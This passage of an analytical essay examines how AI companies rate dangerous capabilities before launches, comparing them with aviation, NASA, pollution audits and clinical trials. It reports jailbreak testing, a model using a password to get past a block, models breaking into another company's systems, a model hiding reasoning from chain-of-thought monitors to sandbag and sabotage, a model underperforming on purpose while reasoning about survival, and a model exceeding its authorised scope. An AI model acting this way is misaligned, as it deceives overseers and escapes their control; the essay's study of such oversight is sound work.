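The two break-ins could reflect a small chance of success against every system or an ability to break into only two of them. If the model had an independent 5 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every system, 20 attempts at each would get it into about 26 of the 40. It would still get into only two if those were easy and the other 38 were beyond it. The company can find out which is true by running more attempts. OpenAI tests models at their strongest settings, with their tendency to refuse largely removed, and still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A reviewer who took 2 out of 40 as the model's limit would therefore depart from OpenAI's approach.

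A refusal rate of 95 per cent could also mean either that the 100 failures are scattered at random or that they all come from one trick that works every time. OpenAI has its staff set a target for each safeguard's effectiveness, but the group finally judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that judgement has no numerical threshold. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

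How reviewers grade the model's use of the password depends on what they think the block was for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements, includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user" in its definition of loss of control. Reviewers will call the act evasion if they regard the block as a security control, but may call it resourceful if they regard the block as a badly configured folder.

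A threshold can also apply to something other than the model under review. On 9 November 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

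The case in the last row of the table resembles Boeing's choice to present MCAS as part of an older system. OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release, but it reviews an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A smaller model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. These are reasonable ways to avoid pointless work, but staff have to estimate how much an update has improved the model before they know whether it needs the full tests.

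### Does a safety case invite one-sided argument?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and give too little weight to other evidence. She would rather analysts look for ways the system could cause harm. The Nimrod's safety case, which left a fatal fire hazard unclassified, fits her objection. So does the imaginary coding model's case, since all three of its arguments start from a reassuring conclusion and nobody had to write the opposite one.

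Defenders of safety cases can reply that engineers make the same assumptions without one, and that writing them down gives critics something definite to attack. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a "defensible" argument, which implies that somebody will challenge it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims and then lists limitations, including that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, though Claude is hardly an independent judge of a case about the safety of Anthropic's own models.

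OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. 卜 describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After a team writes its case for a training run, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond, and then each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run.

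That procedure would meet much of Leveson's objection if the dissenter had enough time and access. But it covers training runs, which come well before a launch, and OpenAI was still putting it into practice. A safety case without such a dissenter remains open to her objection, even if it is clearly written.

### What the older industries predict

Ratings can rise before a launch, so the simplest prediction, that they will only fall, is already wrong. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The same month, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing security incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). OpenAI's change is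 the stronger evidence because a Critical rating brings demanding requirements. The earlier cases support five narrower predictions.

**Disputes will move to staff judgement as tests become too easy for models.** Once models score close to full marks, a test can no longer show that one is safely below a threshold. The decision then depends on opinion, as the likelihood of the brake accident did in the imaginary aircraft example. Companies could prove this prediction wrong by replacing each test that becomes too easy with a harder one and keeping to the scores they had set. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws after Astra scored 100 per cent on an older one, though its stated worry was that the older test might have been contaminated. It also drew on expert assessments before it rated the model Critical.

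**Clarifications of the criteria will cluster near launches.** Microsoft used the phrase "security boundary" to exclude a serious flaw before it had published a definition. A launch review gives staff a reason to settle such wording quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers expect to revise their frameworks as they learn more. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its own framework while it was still preparing Astra, though to add safeguards. This prediction is wrong if changes are spread evenly over time, or if those near launches tighten the rules as often as they relax them.

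Frequent launches make this hard to test. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a third of all days fall in the two weeks before a launch. If five rule changes were made at random times, there would be about a 21 per cent chance that at least three fell in those two-week periods.

**Concerns that fit no risk category will not block a launch.** OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, but describes the approach as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A tester who found that a model was unusually good at manipulating voters would therefore have no threshold to cite. If a company delayed a launch because of such a finding, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

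**Companies will keep relying on old safety reviews after the models they describe have been changed or replaced.** Boeing kept its hazard rating for MCAS after making the function much more powerful. OpenAI expects that most releases may need few new safeguards, because it can reuse safeguards from earlier releases. Its rules call for a fresh review when a significant change, such as a major new feature, makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable. If the prediction is right, some serious incidents will involve tools or updates that a company had treated as covered by an earlier review. Records of companies accepting delays to reopen old reports would be evidence against it.

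**Companies will accept high ratings and argue about the safeguards.** NASA gave the shuttle's booster joint its most serious rating and then waived the requirement for a backup. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI may have been correct, since it had delayed parts of the work so that it could strengthen the safeguards, whereas NASA flew the joint unchanged. This prediction would look wrong if companies published targets for their safeguards in advance and held back models that missed them.

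### Where the comparison breaks down

The FAA can define likelihood in events per flight hour because airlines fly millions of hours. Nobody has a comparable rate for catastrophes caused by AI models. Anthropic instead uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" in its risk report. It supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

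Weaker claims can add up to a stronger one if they are independent enough. Suppose reviewers start with a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model has a hidden fault, and three separate lines of evidence each halve the odds. They end at odds of 1 to 32, or about 3 per cent. If all three lines rest on the same mistaken assumption, together they may justify only one halving, to odds of 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. Reviewers could make either calculation in good faith, and without failure data they would struggle to show which was right.

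The industry also lacks a shared severity scale. OpenAI alone uses two. Its Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The bar in its Preparedness Framework is far higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The company says the two may use different definitions, and OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. But both frameworks word the top two levels for cyberattacks almost identically, so the lower bar for harm has not led to a lower capability threshold.

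AI companies release models much faster than manufacturers release aircraft, and OpenAI gives its quicker pace as a reason to rely on automated tests. Reviewers have less time to investigate each finding, and customers may have moved to a newer model before anyone learns whether a downgrade was right. But frequent launches would help auditors, who could collect enough rating changes in a year or two to look for patterns that would take decades to appear in spaceflight. Launch is also a less definite event for a model, because staff may use it inside the company long before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections.

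An AI model, unlike a brake, may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. If a model breaks no rules in 1,000 realistic tests, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3 per cent. If it recognised 900 of those tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, among the risks it is still researching. It suggests finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

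If a model suspects it is being tested, reviewers also have a reason to downgrade a bad result. If the coding model wrote that the blocked folder looked like part of an exercise, a reviewer could argue that it would never have used the password on a real system. But the model may also have suspected a test in the 999 tasks where it behaved well, so a reviewer who discounts the failure for that reason should discount the successes too.

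## What has happened in AI launch reviews so far?

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a danger threshold. It went back to the five whose answers suggested the model was not, then decided that it was. The same month, OpenAI treated a model as High for cyberattacks for the first time, without proof that it met the criteria for that rating. OpenAI then said its own rules did not require the extra safeguards its critics expected. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in safety tests.

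Most of the predictions drawn from older industries fit at least one of these launches. There is also some evidence against one of them, the prediction that a concern outside the official risk categories will not block a launch.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey replaces the tests

A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model might speed up AI progress so much that the company could no longer assess the risks. Anthropic's policy at the time required a set level of security for such a model, which Opus 4.6 already had. It also required a written case that the company had acceptably reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals.

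Anthropic had planned to rule the threshold out with automated tests, but its *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which it could do so. On one set of research tasks, the cutoff was 0.60 and the model scored 0.61. In another test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster with experimental tools and 190 times faster with the standard ones. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold gain would take an expert about 40 hours. The model still fell short on some tasks. A compiler it had written passed 66 per cent of the harder checks, below the cutoff of 90 per cent.

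Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer provided useful evidence, and relied mainly on the survey of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and maintenance roles.

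Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. Several of their answers were inconsistent, which was a reason to follow up. Some had called the model a possible replacement for a researcher while doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

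Nobody followed up with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, so the follow-up could only lower the count of worrying answers. Anthropic had also not decided in advance how many worrying answers would matter. It wrote that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many of them, across most or all kinds of work, so five out of 16 might not have put the model over the threshold even without the follow-up.

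Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision after a separate internal team critiqued the evidence. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the model was in a grey zone.

The company also wrote the case on misalignment that the threshold would have required, but outsiders could not read it until it was published on 10 February, shortly after the launch. As with OpenSSL's downgrade of its own flaw, the lower rating did not let the company skip the main piece of work, so it is less likely that the company chose the rating for convenience.

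#### What METR found

Anthropic used the survey again in a risk report to argue that automated research was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

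| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but it is Anthropic's interpretation of the answer. METR considered it inaccurate to say that none of the participants believed the threshold was met, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

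METR rated its other objections by severity. It called a problem "significant" if it added real uncertainty without changing the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it was likely to affect that conclusion. It rated none of them critical.

| METR's objection | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer covered any chance from 0 to 50 per cent | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how much AI can do in their own work | Significant |
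| AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not show that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| Follow-up conversations could push people towards answers that imply low risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |

The first objection is the most serious, because if all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher, all 16 would have had to choose "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any number.

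The blogger thezvi made the same criticism in *Claude Opus 4.6*, arguing that a 10 per cent chance should mean the threshold has not been ruled out. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. He also quoted Peter Barnett of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, who said the approach went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. Barnett thought that policy would probably have required a temporary halt to development.

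METR doubted staff judgement because its own trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's results give this some support, since staff estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30 to 700 per cent, although real gains may have differed between jobs.

The form's wording was a less serious problem. Anthropic had said at the top that staff's answers would help it rule the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, so someone unsure of the answer could tell which one their employer expected.

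thezvi wondered whether the follow-up conversations had in effect reminded staff how important it was not to say yes. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations, so its view is only modest evidence against that suspicion.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on evidence from after the launch, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. The lack of reports is informative because, if the model had been able to replace researchers, many customers would have had a reason to use it that way, and somebody would probably have noticed. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

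Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, although it had not shown that it was. The case closely fits the prediction that disputes will move to staff judgement once tests become too easy. Anthropic said it might build harder tasks but expected to rely more on expert opinion.

#### A looser limit for a virus test

Anthropic changed one of its warning thresholds in the same system card. In a trial, PhD-level experts used the model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. It lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be much more helpful to trigger the warning.

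The change made no difference to this launch, because the experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and that the new limit better matched the obstacles people would face in practice. But a later model that averaged three failures would have triggered concern under the old limit but not under the new one. The change fits the prediction that changes to criteria will cluster near launches, though one example is not enough to confirm it.

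Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. It did not think this was a significant risk for this model, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. It warned that teams on tight schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand. Nothing in the system card suggests that time pressure changed a rating.

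### GPT-5.3-Codex: what did the framework require?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, more strictly than it had to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's main cyberattack tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated break-ins, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by an outside firm, Irregular. OpenAI could have cited that result to justify a lower rating, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that level of ability.

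The disagreement was over what the rating required. A model that is good at hacking might help criminals, but it might also use the skill against its own developer, for example by copying itself outside the company or sabotaging research. Some readers took OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to require safeguards against the second risk whenever the company used a model rated High internally.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards and thereby breaking SB 53, a new California law that holds large developers to their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

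OpenAI had already given its interpretation in a note in the system card, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests suggested the model lacked it and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

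Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global rankings for completing tasks on its own.

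OpenAI may well have intended this interpretation all along. Outsiders could check only with drafts or records from when staff wrote the rule. But the interpretation made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning a risk that does not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability.

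OpenAI therefore treated two uncertain abilities differently. It assumed that the model might have High cyber skills because it could not rule them out, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had spent months preparing the safeguards required by the cyber assumption, but it did not yet have the ones that the same assumption about autonomy would have required. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate protection for internal deployment.

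The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced a separate investigation into what Mission Local calls "the OpenAI hack".

OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the Preparedness Framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as covering, among other things, practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI was still preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then it had broader reasons to rewrite the framework, including an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems.

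This case is the clearest match so far for the prediction about criteria. OpenAI clarified the rule in the launch document, removing a requirement that might have applied to that launch.

#### Six jailbreaks that did not block the launch

OpenAI's safeguards against criminals had gaps too. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. OpenAI gave outside testers six harmful prompts and asked for universal jailbreaks that worked on all of them. In 1,375 hours, the testers found six that did and 14 that worked on at least four.

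The company decided these were "not blocking" and that it would fix them. It pointed out that the testers had attacked only one layer of its defences, an automated monitor. Someone who got past the monitor could still lose their account later, once other checks detected a pattern. The company also took the results as a sign that beating the monitor required a lot of effort.

The testers spent an average of about 230 hours per complete universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on about 78 per cent of harmful requests when given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI noted that the more skilled groups of testers had worked faster, and it most needs to stop skilled attackers.

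OpenAI published these findings without downgrading them, left them open and postponed the fixes. This is easier to scrutinise than a quiet change of rating. The decision fits the prediction that companies will accept a high rating and then argue about whether their safeguards are good enough.

This case also partly fits the prediction that companies will rely on old reviews. The testers had tested earlier models, from GPT-5.2-Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, under an older version of the rules on what counted as harmful. OpenAI thought the newer model could change some results, but probably not by much.

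### Astra: a rating that cost something

OpenAI's next big decision was about Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyberattacks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
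| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI announced its first concern the day after identifying it and released Astra 27 days later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

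OpenAI had commercial reasons not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, and that Anthropic had just insisted its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. When Anthropic dropped its own pause promise that February, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

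The rating was not the only reason for the delay. Other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cyberattack test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training because of the incident. A company may follow its rules more strictly than usual just after an embarrassing accident, so the episode is weaker evidence about ordinary launches.

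OpenAI again judged its own safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ran tests designed to tempt the models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but they do not show how much improvement a Critical model needs. OpenAI was still running a new round of jailbreak tests when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient, though it had done more testing by the release two days later.

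#### A worse result with no threshold to cross

On launch day OpenAI also published a result that had got worse. The company watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks as well.

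OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. In its other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is reasonable to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. But OpenAI had cited chain-of-thought monitoring as one of the safeguards when it judged Astra ready, so the results weakened part of the argument for the launch.

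The result did not put a formal launch requirement at risk, because Undermining Safeguards was a research category in OpenAI's 2025 framework, as was sandbagging, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had earlier placed a finding about GPT-5.3-Codex in a research category too. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions in subjects such as biology. In some cases it had reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use. Apollo found little deception overall, so OpenAI may have been right to go ahead with the launch. Both cases fit the prediction that concerns without a risk category will not stop a launch.

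### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch that did not happen

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

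*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported what it had done.

OpenAI formally tracks three abilities, and neither deception nor exceeding instructions is one of them. If the concern had no category, the cancellation is strong evidence against the prediction. But once OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, it treated unauthorised actions by the model as one of the two routes to severe cyber harm, so reviewers of the next Astra model could have counted these results under the cyber category. OpenAI's public explanation was about the model's behaviour and does not show which rule, if any, the model failed.

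Reviewers could have described the results more favorably. They could have called a model that does more than it was asked "over-eager", and listed a small regression on two tests beside the improvements in the system card, as happened with the chain-of-thought result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have taken these results more seriously because they concerned how the model behaved, while the chain-of-thought result concerned what the model could do when told to hide.

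Cancelling this launch probably also lost OpenAI less than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have. OpenAI had released Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a model nearly as new. A company with no recent model to sell, or with a rival about to overtake it, would face a harder choice. The case shows that a finding can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not how large a loss the company would accept.

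### Why there is no failure rate

These cases involve two companies in a single year, and people outside those companies heard of each case because somebody published or leaked it. Counting them would not reliably show how often AI reviewers hold to their findings.

System cards normally come out with a model, so they contain little about models that a company quietly dropped. Ray notes that when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed it the same day. Without that report, the public might have heard nothing, and the record would have looked worse for OpenAI than it should. The public might also not hear about a downgrade that reviewers agreed on before anyone wrote the card, which would make the record look better than it should.

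On 16 September OpenAI introduced a scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and released six reports covering the previous six months. Such reports can be valuable to researchers, but voluntary disclosure does not remove the problem. A company cannot report behaviour it failed to notice, and the number of reports depends partly on how hard it looks for such behaviour, so a developer with more reports may simply have better monitoring.

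Even a detailed public document can omit important information. Anthropic published the first answers of all 16 people in its survey, which was more than it had to do, and readers could see that five had given worrying answers. One of those five had never answered the question, but METR learned this only because Anthropic disclosed it in private correspondence.

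## Does it help to give severity ratings to someone independent?

METR caught the mistake in Anthropic's account of its staff survey, but Anthropic decided which documents to share and could have stopped METR from publishing. METR was therefore only partly independent of the company. Anyone who has an outsider assign severity ratings must settle at least four questions.

| Question about the rater | What can go wrong | Example |
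|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A harsh rating may cost the rater a contract or a promotion | The people who did certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA included Boeing employees |
| Who appoints? | Managers can pick somebody lenient | At NASA Ames, a project's manager appointed the board that approved lower ratings |
| Who can overrule? | The rating lasts only until it becomes inconvenient | The F-35 programme's director of engineering ordered three of the 2018 downgrades |
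| Does the rater know the deadline? | The rater may hurry | FDA approvals piled up just before review deadlines |

A company can change one of these and leave the rest alone, so readers learn little from the word "independent" alone. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in which researchers changed who paid pollution auditors and who appointed them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

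Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. To help keep auditors from getting too close to the factories, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report.

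Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that factories, auditors and the regulator all considered the audit results unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

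Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
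- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. The table gives the share of readings for particles in smoke that were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
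| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded this limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

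Some firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the central fund was paying, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. These penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment. Honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

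The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, random checks do little if a factory can still choose its auditor, since auditors known for leniency would keep getting work.

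Severity ratings would be harder to check this way. A college can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can measure the chance that a swerving aircraft will seriously injure three people. The aircraft company could ask a second team to rate a random sample of findings without seeing the first ratings. But if it paid raters for agreeing with that team, they might learn to guess the usual answer instead of looking for the right one.

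### Doctors who know which treatment a patient had

Medical trials offer evidence on how raters' knowledge affects their ratings. A blinded assessor judges how a patient is doing without knowing which treatment the patient received, while an unblinded assessor knows and may hope the new treatment works.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, mostly in the same patients. The unblinded assessors, who knew which treatment each patient had received, recorded 26 per cent fewer failures. The gap was 35 per cent among patients who got the experimental treatment and 18 per cent among the others, so the experimental treatments looked better than they should have.

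On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 per cent. If blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of failure (an odds ratio of 0.5), unblinded ones would have found an odds ratio of about 0.32. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 57 per cent.

The bias came from a small number of judgements. In the typical trial with suitable data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78 per cent of patients, and in the typical trial overall, changing the verdict on about 3 per cent of patients would have removed the bias. So if two teams of launch reviewers agree on most findings, that should not reassure an auditor much, because the few they disagree about might be the ones that would have stopped the launch.

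In a larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found no such effect. They compared trials that had blinded assessors with similar trials that did not. In 46 sets of trials with subjective outcomes, the estimated treatment effects differed by about 1 per cent on average, and the true difference could easily have been zero. They concluded that blinding might matter less than people believe, or that their method had missed its effect because the trials differed in other ways. They still advised researchers to use blinding.

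The smaller study deserves more weight because comparing two assessors of the same patients removes most differences between trials. However, most of its trials tested surgery or other procedures, and in every trial the assessors might have differed for reasons other than blinding, such as one of them judging a wound from a photograph. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of this research, rates the evidence that unblinded assessors overstate benefits as moderately certain when it comes from comparisons within a trial, and less certain when it comes from comparisons between trials.

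The size of the bias also seems to depend on what people are judging. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* covers trials in which everyone knew who was getting which drug. Compared with central reviewers, doctors at the trial sites slightly overestimated how well the drugs delayed the cancer's growth, but not how many patients responded. Only about half of the reports that claimed to have used both groups published both results.

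A launch reviewer can't easily avoid knowing which product is under review. A company could hide the launch date and the rating that would block the launch, but these trials did not test that.

### Who chooses the cases?

Large clinical trials often have a central committee of specialists judge possible heart attacks and similar events. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) compared these committees' verdicts with those of staff at the trial sites in 47 trials with 275,078 patients. On average, using the committees' verdicts did not change the estimated treatment effect.

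The site staff were blinded in 35 of those trials, so the committees had little bias to correct. In the other 12, the result seemed to depend on how cases reached the committee. A ratio below 1 in the table means the site staff saw more benefit from the new treatment than the committee did.

| Site staff | Who found the committee's cases | Trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Various | 35 | 1.00 |
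| Unblinded | Somebody independent of the site staff | 2 | 0.76 |
| Unblinded | The site staff | 10 | 1.11 |

The 0.76 comes from only two trials, and neither it nor 1.11 differs clearly from 1. But the difference between the three groups was statistically significant. A simple explanation is that the committee can judge only the events doctors report, and a doctor who believes in a drug may not report a patient's chest pain as a possible heart attack.

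A fifth question, beyond the original four, is who chooses what the rater sees. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod, but BAE Systems gave it a misleading impression of how much work was finished. An independent severity owner would have the same problem if they received only the findings that a project team had labelled as hazards.

#### Two drugs, rated again

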